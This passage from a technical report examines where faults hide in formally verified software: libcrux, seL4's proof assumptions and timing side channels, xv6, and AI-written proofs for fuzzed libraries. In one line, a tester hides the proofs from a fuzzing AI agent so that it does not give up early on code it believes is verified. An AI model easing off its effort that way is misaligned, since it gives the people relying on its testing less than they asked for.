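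In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which coordinates several computers that hold copies of the same data. Jones (2017) quoted the study's abstract in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list about system safety. The abstract reports 16 bugs found through code review and testing. Many were serious and could crash servers, return wrong results to clients or invalidate the verification guarantees.

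A reply under the same title by Faria (2017) added that the bugs were in the specification, the "shim layer" and the auxiliary tools. The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. The auxiliary tools include scripts that start the verifier and print its result, so a mistake in them could make a failed proof look successful. The researchers found no bugs in the distributed protocols, although they looked specifically for them and spent more than eight months on the work.

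A weak specification can be easy to miss. IronFleet's specification, for example, doesn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If a client resends a request to add 10 to an account, a server could add 20 in total and still meet the specification.

### The dispute over libcrux

Bhargavan's essay describes the record of an older library, HACL\*, which consists of about 245,000 lines of verified code in the language F\*. Tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from this code. The package also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in their specifications. More often, users on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not cover found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number.

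The newer libcrux includes some HACL\* code, translated into Rust, along with new Rust code for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A tool called hax translates the new code into F\* for the proofs. The first fault to attract wide attention was in separate, unverified code that replaced an instruction some Arm processors lack. According to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), arguments were passed to this code incorrectly, so on those processors the library computed wrong shared keys and invalid signatures. The developers fixed the bug in the next version. Bhargavan, who introduced it, explains that the modern Arm machines used for testing never ran the replacement code.

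In early February 2026, the audit firm Symbolic Software published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. A week later, Bhargavan maintained in an essay that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In reply, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) listed three faults in the files that contain the ML-KEM specification and proofs.

The first is a rounding error in the specification. ML-KEM stores numbers in d bits and later expands them to the range below 3,329. The expansion of x is

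$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor,$$

where the term $2^{d-1}$, half the divisor, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The specification added 1,664, which is right for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, it therefore gave 832 when the answer is 0. (Symbolic Software states that the specification was wrong for every input at all five widths it lists. That goes too far: for d = 11 and x = 0, both formulas give 0.)

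The second fault is in the specification of encryption, which omitted a step and so added two polynomials in incompatible representations. The third is a lemma stating that a function that extracts 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095) returns only numbers that fit in one bit. Somebody apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit version without changing the bound.

F\* should have rejected a false lemma, but it never checked the proof because the default build "admits" slow files, accepting their statements without checking the proofs. Symbolic Software found no automatic test that switched the checking on. The project's status table listed the file containing the lemma as fully verified, while that file's opening comment gave a weaker status. Bhargavan, however, writes that all the code must be reverified before anyone merges a proposed change. A reviewer can settle such a disagreement by reading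 the build files, which are public.

Symbolic Software confirms that the Rust code was right in the two cases where the specification was faulty. The third fault was a false statement about a function, and the post reports no wrong output from that function. These three findings therefore don't contradict Bhargavan's statement about the *code*, but they do refute the claim of a complete proof. Finishing the proofs would have exposed the wrong definition, because the code disagrees with it and an honest attempt to prove them equal would have failed. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that finished proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. Running a proof tests the specification as well as the program, which is a further reason to find out whether anyone ran it.

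Symbolic Software (2026) later reported two departures from the ML-DSA standard in the running code, both of which Cryspen had fixed by 6 March. It also found a false axiom behind the proofs about vector instructions. The checker accepts axioms without proof, and a false one can make it possible to prove anything. In April, Symbolic Software (2026) built examples in which hax, without warning, translates a Rust program into a model that differs from it in a way that matters for security. These programs were specially constructed, so they show that such mismatches can occur, but not that libcrux contains one.

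*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports a total of 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, with nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine is a counter that can wrap around and repeat a message number under the same key, the condition that made the attack on WPA2 so damaging. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells audits, and Cryspen sells verified software, so each side has a commercial interest in its interpretation. Their accounts are closer on the main point than their tone suggests, because both place most of the faults outside the verified code.

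Users can find it hard to make that distinction themselves. RustSec's *Incorrect Output of Incremental Portable SHAKE API* (2026), an advisory about another libcrux fault, names the two affected functions and the repaired version but doesn't say whether either function had a proof.

### The parser in front of lean-zip

Fuzzing the compression library lean-zip revealed one fault in Lean's runtime and another in the library itself. Before the test, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running it would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found that a malformed archive could make the program request more memory than the machine has and crash.

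The crash was in the archive reader, which took a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. Lean-zip's proofs cover compression and decompression. The archive reader has no theorems, even though an attacker's file reaches it before any verified function.

The runtime fault affects more programs, because every Lean program that uses the same kind of array depends on that runtime. Proofs about a hundred such programs would all depend on the same few lines of C++ being correct.

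### Where the faults were

| Case | Faults outside the proved code | Faults in the proved code |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested with Csmith | Six in the front end, two from the description of a processor, a handful of crashes | None found |
| CompCert, reviewed in 2022 | Mainly in expanding and printing instructions | None found |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 16 in specifications, shim layers and tools | None found in the protocols |
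| HACL\*, by its developers' account | Two in specifications, more in C stubs | None reported |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, by their critics' account | Nine in unverified code, four in specifications and proofs | None where a completed, checked proof had covered the code |
| lean-zip | One in the runtime, one in the archive reader | No memory fault found |

The right-hand column is partly true by definition. If a checker has accepted a proof and the proof's assumptions all hold, the code can break the proved property only if the checker is wrong. Comparing proved code with similar unproved code is more informative. Csmith found optimisation bugs in every other compiler and none in CompCert's proved stages, which suggests the proof removed faults that would otherwise have been there.

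We can't calculate a rate from the table, because nobody searched all these systems in the same way. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and wrong outputs, but it would not have found a misstated specification in libcrux, because the program's output was correct. The HACL\* record comes from people who built the library. In every case except lean-zip, specialists wrote the proofs over years, so the table offers little evidence about the much larger number of proofs that AI agents now produce.

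The size of the unverified part is a poor measure of security risk. HACL\*'s stubs made up about 1% of the code but had more reported bugs than the rest. A reviewer can learn more by following untrusted data from where it enters the program and marking each function on its path as proved or unproved. The reviewer should check the build just as carefully, including which compiler and options produced the released program, which proofs the automatic build really checks, and whether anyone has tested the glue code on every supported processor. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in libcrux. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether their automatic builds ran the proofs.

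## Checking the machine and the attacker: seL4 and what its proofs leave out

Even a proof about machine code assumes that the processor behaves as modeled. A security proof also assumes limits on what an attacker can do and observe, and a real attacker may be able to observe more. The seL4 kernel is a good case for examining both assumptions because researchers have spent nearly two decades proving properties of it and publish a list of what the proofs assume.

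A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does little else. Drivers, file systems and networking run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. The small size made the proofs feasible, because verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size.

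Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities. A capability is a token that the kernel keeps. It refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. A program can pass a capability on if it has the right to, but it can't forge one.

### From the specification to the binary

The chain of proofs starts from an abstract specification, which describes in logic what the kernel does in response to every call and interrupt. On 29 July 2009 the team finished proving that the C code, then about 8,500 lines, does nothing the specification doesn't allow. This is a refinement proof, like CompCert's, and it took 200,000 lines. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years without the reusable tools, while Murray, Matichuk and colleagues give about 25 in *seL4*.

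By 2014 the team had also linked the C code to the compiled kernel by checking the compiler's output with automatic tools. These tools include SMT solvers, which give less assurance than the proof assistant that checks the rest of the proof chain, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

The specification could itself be insecure, so two further proofs address it directly. The 2011 integrity proof establishes that the running program's capabilities authorise every change to the system's state. The confidentiality proof followed in 2013, when the kernel had 8,830 lines of C. Refinement can break a confidentiality policy, so Murray and colleagues chose a formulation that refinement preserves. This let them reason about the specification instead of the code, which they estimate reduced the work about tenfold.

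The specification is also hard to use for verifying programs that run on seL4. Whoever does this needs to know exactly what each kernel call guarantees, and the reference manual explains this in English. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a July 2026 paper from the University of New South Wales, Sison points out that nobody has proved that the abstract specification matches those explanations. This is hard to prove for calls that wait for another program to act, because a single call then spans several entries into the kernel, with any number of unrelated events in between. Sison reports that the first such proofs are almost complete.

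### The information-flow theorem

The confidentiality theorem applies to a system divided into partitions, each a group of programs together with the memory and kernel objects they use. A policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem is a variant of noninterference, a property defined by comparing two executions with different secrets. If the policy forbids information flow from one partition to another, nothing in the first can affect what the second observes, as long as the model includes that kind of observation.

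Murray and colleagues assume a strong attacker. In their model, all programs outside the kernel are malicious and work together once the system has started. The attackers know the whole system's code and configuration, and can run any instructions and try any kernel call. The only thing they don't know is the private contents of other partitions.

The theorem rules out leaks through storage channels inside the kernel. In a storage channel, one program passes information to another by changing something the other can read, such as a counter, an error code or the amount of free memory. The theorem also covers the order of events, but not how long they take.

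It applies only to systems set up in a particular way:

- No device may access memory directly.
- Partitions receive no interrupts, so a driver has to keep asking its device whether anything has happened.
- Partitions can't pass capabilities to one another.
- The kernel switches between partitions on a fixed schedule, so that one partition's workload doesn't affect when another runs.
- The first program to start, which holds all the authority, hands it out according to the policy and then deletes itself.

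Some of these restrictions came from the proof, which revealed features that partitions must not use with each other. For example, deleting a capability can have an effect that another partition can see. The proof revealed no information leak that required a change to the kernel's code. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that violates the restrictions.

The fixed schedule was restrictive because developers had to compile it into the kernel and could not change it while the system ran. In June 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced a verified extension that lets a system switch between several prepared schedules. A system can now give each partition long turns during startup and short ones afterwards.

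### Which processors and configurations

"seL4 is verified" is true only of particular versions of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* list with three proofs that Proofcraft has completed but that are still listed there as in progress.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
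| 32-bit Arm, hosting virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, but not the fast path | No | No |
| Any version running on several cores | No | No | No |

The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for the most common calls. seL4 has no proof of integrity or confidentiality for x86 processors, which most desktop computers and servers use.

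The restriction in the last row is also serious, because nearly all modern processors have several cores. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028.

The project's own pages are not quite consistent about which binaries the proofs cover. According to a seL4 Foundation summary, the proofs reach the binary code of the Arm and RISC-V versions, but the list of configurations gives binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite board. Anyone relying on the compiled kernel for another processor should ask the developers for the check that covers it.

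### The assumptions, and two that failed

The seL4 Foundation's current list of assumptions is short enough to go through in full:

- The handwritten assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating limits.
- The code that manages the caches is correct and has no effect on what the kernel does. This includes the TLB, a small cache that stores recent translations of memory addresses.
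- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel correctly and leave it in the right initial state.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team proved the conditions that it believes are necessary for this, but no tool checks that the list of conditions is complete.
- Devices that access memory directly are absent or don't misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.
- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The page comments, "We know this not to be the case."

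The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker is correct. The page advises readers to worry about the other assumptions first, and events in 2026 support this advice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes two faults that affected verified configurations because the faults were in parts the proofs assume to be correct.

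The more serious fault was a missing check in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, which could let a program crash the whole system. The developers rated it critical. It was present in every earlier version and affected the Sabre Lite configuration, which has the longest list of proofs. To cause the crash, a program needed a particular authority that neither of the two usual frameworks for building seL4 systems gives to its components. The other fault was that the kernel didn't properly save and restore one processor register when it switched between virtual machines on Arm. The release fixes both.

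The seL4 Foundation says the low-level parts outside the proof have been thoroughly reviewed by hand, but that review evidently missed the cache fault for years. By contrast, proof work on the real-time version of the kernel uncovered several of the other issues fixed in the same release.

The worst fault in the release could have let an attacker run code with the kernel's full authority, but it affected only certain unverified x86 configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. Anthropic reported a number of the issues fixed in that release.

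### Attackers who started inside

The proofs are meant to guarantee isolation between partitions, so a fair test is to let an attacker into one and see whether they can reach the others. DARPA, the US defence research agency, arranged such tests in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A red team, hired to attack the system, started inside one partition of a seL4-based vehicle and tried but failed to reach the rest. DARPA also invited attendees of the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

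These results are encouraging because the attackers faced complete vehicles, including unproved parts such as drivers and the boot code. But a failed attack shows only that particular people didn't find a way through in the time they had. The cache fault repaired in July 2026 was presumably in the 32-bit Arm kernels of that period, and it wasn't found until this year. The attackers were also trying to take control of a vehicle, which mainly tests integrity. Their failure is little evidence about whether one partition could learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

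### How programs leak through time

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches. Programs that take turns on a core share these caches, even if the kernel gives each program separate memory.

A program can expose information about another program through a cache they share. It fills the cache with its own data, waits while the other program runs, and then reads its data back. Most of the reads are fast, but a few are slow because the other program needed the space and pushed that data out. The pattern of slow reads shows which parts of the cache the other program used. If those parts depend on a secret, the pattern also reveals something about the secret. Branch predictors, which record how earlier decisions in a program turned out, can leak information in the same way.

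This is a covert channel if both programs cooperate, and a side channel if the program with the secret leaks it by accident. The confidentiality theorem covers neither, because the kernel's model includes no cache or clock.

Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026, and that month participants in an online forum debated how much the proof is worth if it leaves out side channels. The concern is sound, and the primary source for it is the seL4 Foundation's own list of assumptions. The common defence that a hardware leak would defeat any other operating system too is a reason to prefer seL4 to the alternatives, but it doesn't make a secret on seL4 safe.

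### Why Spectre leaves the theorem true

The Spectre attacks made this gap a more general problem. They exploit processors that guess which way a program will branch, run ahead, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. Afterwards the registers and memory look as if the extra instructions had never run, so a model without caches is still accurate about the state it includes. But those instructions may have read a secret and loaded data into the cache at a position that depends on the secret, and that data stays there after the results are discarded.

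Let $O(s)$ be everything that the model lets an attacker observe when the secret is $s$, and let $T(s)$ be the times the attacker can measure on the real machine. The theorem establishes the equation on the left, while the attack uses the difference on the right:

$$O(s_1) = O(s_2), \qquad T(s_1) \neq T(s_2).$$

The attack is consistent with the theorem because it violates the assumption that $O$ includes everything the attacker can observe.

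Before Spectre, people often treated covert channels as a minor threat because they seemed to require a malicious insider. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) points out that Spectre uses a covert channel without an insider. The attacker makes the processor run fragments of a non-malicious program on a wrong guess, and those fragments act as the channel's sender. An operating system therefore can't rely on trusted programs to keep their own secrets out of the cache.

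### Time protection and what it measured

Ge and colleagues propose that kernels should provide "time protection" just as they already provide memory protection. They built a version of seL4 to do this.

It divides the larger caches between partitions. Which part of such a cache a page of memory can occupy depends on the page's physical address, so the kernel can sort pages into groups, called colours, that never compete. A cache of size $S$ in which each address has $w$ possible places, with pages of size $P$, has

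$$\frac{S}{wP}$$

colours. The level-2 cache in their Intel processor holds 256 KiB with eight places per address, so with 4 KiB pages it has 8 colours. The level-1 data cache holds 32 KiB, also with eight places, which gives a single colour and nothing to divide.

The kernel therefore empties the level-1 caches and branch predictors whenever it switches partitions. Emptying a cache takes longer when it holds more changed data to write back, which would itself leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed.

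Finally, each partition gets its own copy of the kernel. Ge and colleagues showed why this is necessary in an experiment where a sender made one of three kernel calls or did nothing, while a receiver timed its own memory accesses. Even with the partitions' own memory divided by colour, 0.79 bits leaked to the receiver every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, because both partitions used the same kernel code. With separate kernels and the other measures, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits.

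The measure here is mutual information. If the sender chooses among $n$ equally likely signals $i$ and the receiver measures a time $o$, it is

$$\mathcal{M} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{n} \int p(o \mid i)\, \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid i)}{p(o)}\, do,$$

which is the average number of bits that the receiver learns from each signal. If the time doesn't depend on the signal, $p(o \mid i)$ equals $p(o)$, the logarithm is zero and nothing leaks.

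Noise makes the estimate slightly positive even when there is no leak, so Ge and colleagues shuffled the data 100 times to destroy any real connection between signals and times. They used the results to calculate how large an estimate noise alone could plausibly produce. The table gives the leaks in thousandths of a bit, with that noise limit in brackets.

| Shared hardware | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
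|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Level-1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Level-2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Nearly all the large leaks become indistinguishable from noise. The clear exception is the level-2 cache on Intel, which still leaks about 2% as much as before. At that rate, 0.05 bits per signal, a cooperating sender could transmit a 256-bit key in about 5,000 signals, or ten seconds if each took 2 milliseconds. Ge and colleagues blame the prefetcher, which loads data that the processor expects to need soon. Switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the noise limit of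 4.1 thousandths.

For the branch target buffer on Arm, the noise limit after protection is ten times the original leak, so the test couldn't have detected a leak of the original size. Ge and colleagues acknowledge more generally that sampled data can never prove the absence of a leak.

The protection adds little overhead. Emptying the level-1 caches takes at most 27 microseconds on the Intel machine and 45 on the Arm one, and a switch typically happens every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Emptying every cache on the Intel machine would take about twenty times as long. But if a program is actively trying to send a secret out, the method works only when one partition runs at a time. Programs on different cores can signal to each other by how heavily they use the connection to memory, and Ge and colleagues think this is probably impossible to prevent on current hardware.

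### How far the proof of time protection has got

Measurements can't rule out leaks that nobody tested for, so the next step is a proof, which isn't finished. Researchers defined time protection for operating systems in 2023 and are now adding it to seL4's existing proofs for RISC-V. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes the plan, which is to prove time protection for the abstract specification, adapt the refinement proof so that it preserves the property, and then extend the result to the C code.

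The abstract specification did not need to record which memory addresses the kernel uses, because they made no difference to its results. Those addresses do affect the caches, so the extended specification keeps a set of "touched addresses". The main thing to prove is that, while the kernel serves a partition, this set contains only addresses that the policy assigns to that partition. Several student theses from November 2025 deal with parts of this work. Liang works on the record of addresses in *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, and another thesis updates the kernel's invariants.

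One-way communication is harder to enforce than strict isolation. Suppose a public program may write messages to a shared page for a secret program to read, but nothing may flow back. When the secret program reads the page, it changes the contents of the level-2 cache. The public program can detect this change by timing its own accesses, so reading a message sends information back. A third thesis tested three remedies on existing hardware. Copying the messages was slow, reserving part of the cache wasted space, and trying to empty the relevant part by loading other data into it still leaked.

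The eventual theorem will be conditional on the hardware, and ordinary processors don't meet the conditions. Sison lists what was missing on the platforms that the group examined:

- an instruction that empties all the small caches and predictors on a core, without also emptying the large caches
- a hardware mechanism that waits until a fixed time before the next partition starts
- large caches that the kernel can divide flexibly and empty one part at a time.

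Software substitutes exist for some of these features, but proving that they work requires an exact model of how the processor chooses which data to discard, and manufacturers rarely publish that. The group, working with ETH Zürich, now has all three features on Cheshire, an open RISC-V design. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists no verified configuration for Cheshire, so no processor yet has both the hardware features and a completed seL4 proof.

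### xv6: a proof that starts from the hardware

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) also addresses the lower-level assumptions directly. It verifies xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system from MIT, whose 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions.

The proof covers those instructions running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. The model uses RISC-V International's official formal description for the processor cores. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and power failures. Everything in the model runs concurrently and can interleave even in the middle of an instruction, for example while one core is looking up an address in a table that another core is changing.

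The main theorem implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment. The theorem also covers a few programs that run on the kernel. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of the listed error messages.

| | seL4 on 32-bit Arm | xv6 on RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
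| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Managing the TLB | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Devices that access memory directly | Assumed absent or harmless | Proved for the modelled disk controller |
| Several cores | Not covered | Eight cores |
| Compiler | Checked by separate tools | Not trusted, since the proof is about its output |
| Leaks between programs | Ruled out for storage channels in the kernel | Not covered |
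| Leaks through timing | Not covered | Not covered |

AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, and the project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The researchers planned the overall approach and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as the paper.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also uncovered a bug in the official description of the RISC-V processor, which the proof assumes is correct. Detailed hardware models can therefore be wrong too, although using one in a large proof is evidently a good way to find its mistakes.

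The theorem still depends on the proof checker and the whole hardware model being correct, and on the actual chip matching the model. The model lets cores reorder their memory reads but keeps writes in order. The RISC-V standard allows more reordering, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to every RISC-V chip. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system ever produces any output.

seL4's older proof is still stronger on secrecy. The xv6 theorem shows that a hostile program can't damage the kernel, but it doesn't rule out that program learning what another one is doing, even through ordinary shared data. To cover timing as well, a proof would need the hardware detail of the xv6 model, seL4's comparison of two executions, and a description of cache behavior that real chips follow.

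## A worked reading: machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced machine-checked proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Its model Claude wrote them in a project with Theorem, a verification start-up. The headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) has Claude verifying all 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives a narrower account, which fits the five-part form:

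| Part | In this result | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong output, leaked secrets |
| Model | 239 compiled RISC-V programs under a modelled Linux | Functions that no test calls, builds for other processors |
| Bound | Every input under 64 MB | Longer inputs |
| Assumptions | One thread, no dynamic linking, a fixed amount of memory | Interference between threads, machines with more memory |
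| Trusted base | Rocq's proof checker, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the wording of each theorem | |

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects. A fuzzer, like a verifier, needs a harness to call the library. The harness's entry point is a function that takes an array of bytes. For an XML library, that function might create a parser, pass it the bytes and free the memory. The fuzzer calls the function repeatedly with different bytes and reports any crash.

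Anthropic and Theorem kept these tests but replaced the sampling with a proof. In outline, each theorem about a compiled program b has the form

$$\forall d: \quad |d| < N \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every run of } b \text{ on input } d \text{ exits normally},$$

where d is the input, N is 64 MB, and "run" means a run in the model of RISC-V and Linux. Claude wrote the proofs for the Rocq proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

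A proof about machine code has to account for every instruction. Here, for example, is a RISC-V loop that clears a buffer:

```
loop:  sb   zero, 0(a0)     # store a zero byte at address a0
       addi a0, a0, 1       # move to the next address
       bne  a0, a1, loop    # repeat unless a0 equals a1
```

Register a0 starts at the beginning of the buffer, and a1 holds the address just past its end. A suitable invariant is that a0 lies inside the buffer at the start of each loop iteration, which makes the store safe. After the addition, a0 is either still inside the buffer or equal to a1, in which case the loop stops. This argument works for any buffer length except zero. If the buffer is empty, a0 equals a1 at the start, so the first store writes outside the buffer, and the loop continues through memory. The proof therefore needs the precondition that the buffer isn't empty, and each place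 the program calls this code needs another proof that the precondition holds.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The effort connects the proofs closely to the code. When a language model writes its own formal version of source code, that version can differ from the original. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which such versions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, accept this risk and try to control it. Their AI agents copied functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems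 about the copies. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions so far, and the work has produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of those bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory from ordinary Python code. But the proofs are still about the copies, and only testing connects them to the interpreter, a step that a proof about the binary doesn't need.

### What counts as a failure

The general property is almost the same for all 239 programs, which makes it harder for an empty specification to go unnoticed. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, now catalogued as CVE-2026-56132. This is good evidence that the theorems are not empty, because theorems that any program could satisfy would not have exposed these faults.

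How much each theorem shows about a library depends on its harness. The 239 entry points average just under two per library, and a library may offer hundreds of functions. If a harness rejects nearly all inputs early, like the FreeRTOS one for TCP packets, the theorem would be easy to prove but would cover little of the code. A coverage report for the same fuzz test would show this. A harness may also call functions in an order that real programs don't follow. The library that Lim and colleagues constructed satisfies a theorem of this kind but fails when a client reads from it twice.

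In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues ask whether developers maintain harnesses as projects change or let them stagnate. The danger for the proofs is that a library gains a function and nobody adds it to the harness, so the old theorem remains true but doesn't cover the new function.

The short wording of the property also leaves the formal statement to specify what counts as a memory error, since machine code has no arrays, and whether "exits normally" rules out a program that runs forever.

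None of this concerns whether the output is right. A certificate parser that misreads an expiry date and returns the wrong year still exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which the same team published six weeks later, describes such faults as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some fuzz harnesses do check results, for example by compressing the input, decompressing it and stopping with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that such a harness never fails also proves that compression loses nothing, so two theorems with the same form can differ greatly in strength.

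Memory safety protects secrets only partially. It prevents leaks like Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL fault that let attackers read past the end of a buffer and recover servers' private keys, but not leaks through timing or through old data left inside a buffer.

OpenNET describes two further results from the project that do concern correct behaviour. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, with a proof that it follows CPython's semantics. The project also ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters, and 99.95% gave the same result. The other 850 or so involved known edge cases. These tests were necessary because, as Andrews and Zhang point out, Python has no precise written definition, so the project had to check its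 formal definition against the real interpreter.

### A program that few people run

The proofs remove the compiler from the trusted base only for the RISC-V programs. Zellic's announcement quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people use these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. Anyone who compiles the source for x86 has to trust the compiler, and the source can behave differently there.

For example, suppose a parser looks up each byte of its input in a table of 256 entries:

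```
kind = table[c];    /* c has type char */
```

Compilers for RISC-V treat a `char` as a number from 0 to 255, so every lookup stays inside the table. Compilers for x86 normally treat it as a number from −128 to 127. The byte 200 then becomes −56, and the program reads 56 places before the start of the table. A proof about the RISC-V program would succeed, but the x86 program would still have a memory fault. Fuzzing the x86 build could find the fault quickly, which is one reason to keep fuzzing a library after proving theorems about it.

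The proved programs also contain musl, a small C library, while most Linux systems use the larger glibc. Each program is static, so all its library code is in one file. On an ordinary system, a program usually loads its libraries when it starts, and their versions may differ from the ones in the proof. Many applications also call these libraries from several threads, which the model excludes.

The fixed amount of memory can act as a second bound that is easy to overlook. If a program needs ten times as much memory as its input takes up, a 60 MB file requires 600 MB. If the model provides less, the memory request fails and the program takes its error exit, so the theorem holds even though the program never processes the whole file in any run. On a machine with more memory, the program would continue into code that the proof covers only for smaller files. Readers should therefore check the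 memory limit as well as the input limit.

Finally, some theorems are about code that Claude patched after finding faults in it, so users of those libraries have to check whether their installed version includes the patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 therefore counts only successes, and calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts.

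### Why 64 MB is strong evidence and still a bound

Fuzzers usually keep their inputs short, often a few kilobytes, because short inputs run faster and fuzzing depends on many runs. If 64 MB means 2²⁶ bytes, the number of possible inputs below the limit has about 161.6 million digits, so any fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

This comparison is unfair to fuzzing, since most inputs make a program do much the same thing and a good fuzzer looks for the exceptions. Proof has a clearer advantage with faults that need a long input. Suppose a parser counts the items in a list with a 16-bit variable, and each item takes two bytes. The count returns to zero at the 65,536th item, so no input shorter than 128 KiB can trigger the fault. A fuzzer limited to 4 KiB inputs will never find it. Anyone attempting a proof has to account for the overflow, because no invariant that ignores it will hold.

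The limit applies to the length of the input, not to the numbers inside it, so the proof also covers a 20-byte file whose stated record count is large enough to overflow a size calculation.

However, some faults need more than 64 MB. Suppose a parser reserves k bytes of memory for every byte of an input of length n, and calculates the total in 32 bits. The total wraps when

$$k \times n \geq 2^{32}.$$

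Since n is less than 2²⁶, this can happen within the bound only if k is greater than 64. With k = 16, the shortest dangerous input is 256 MiB. The theorem would be true, but opening a 300 MiB file could still corrupt the program's memory. This matters little for a parser that accepts only short network messages, but a library that reads video files or disk images routinely handles inputs over 64 MB.

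### What the proofs cost

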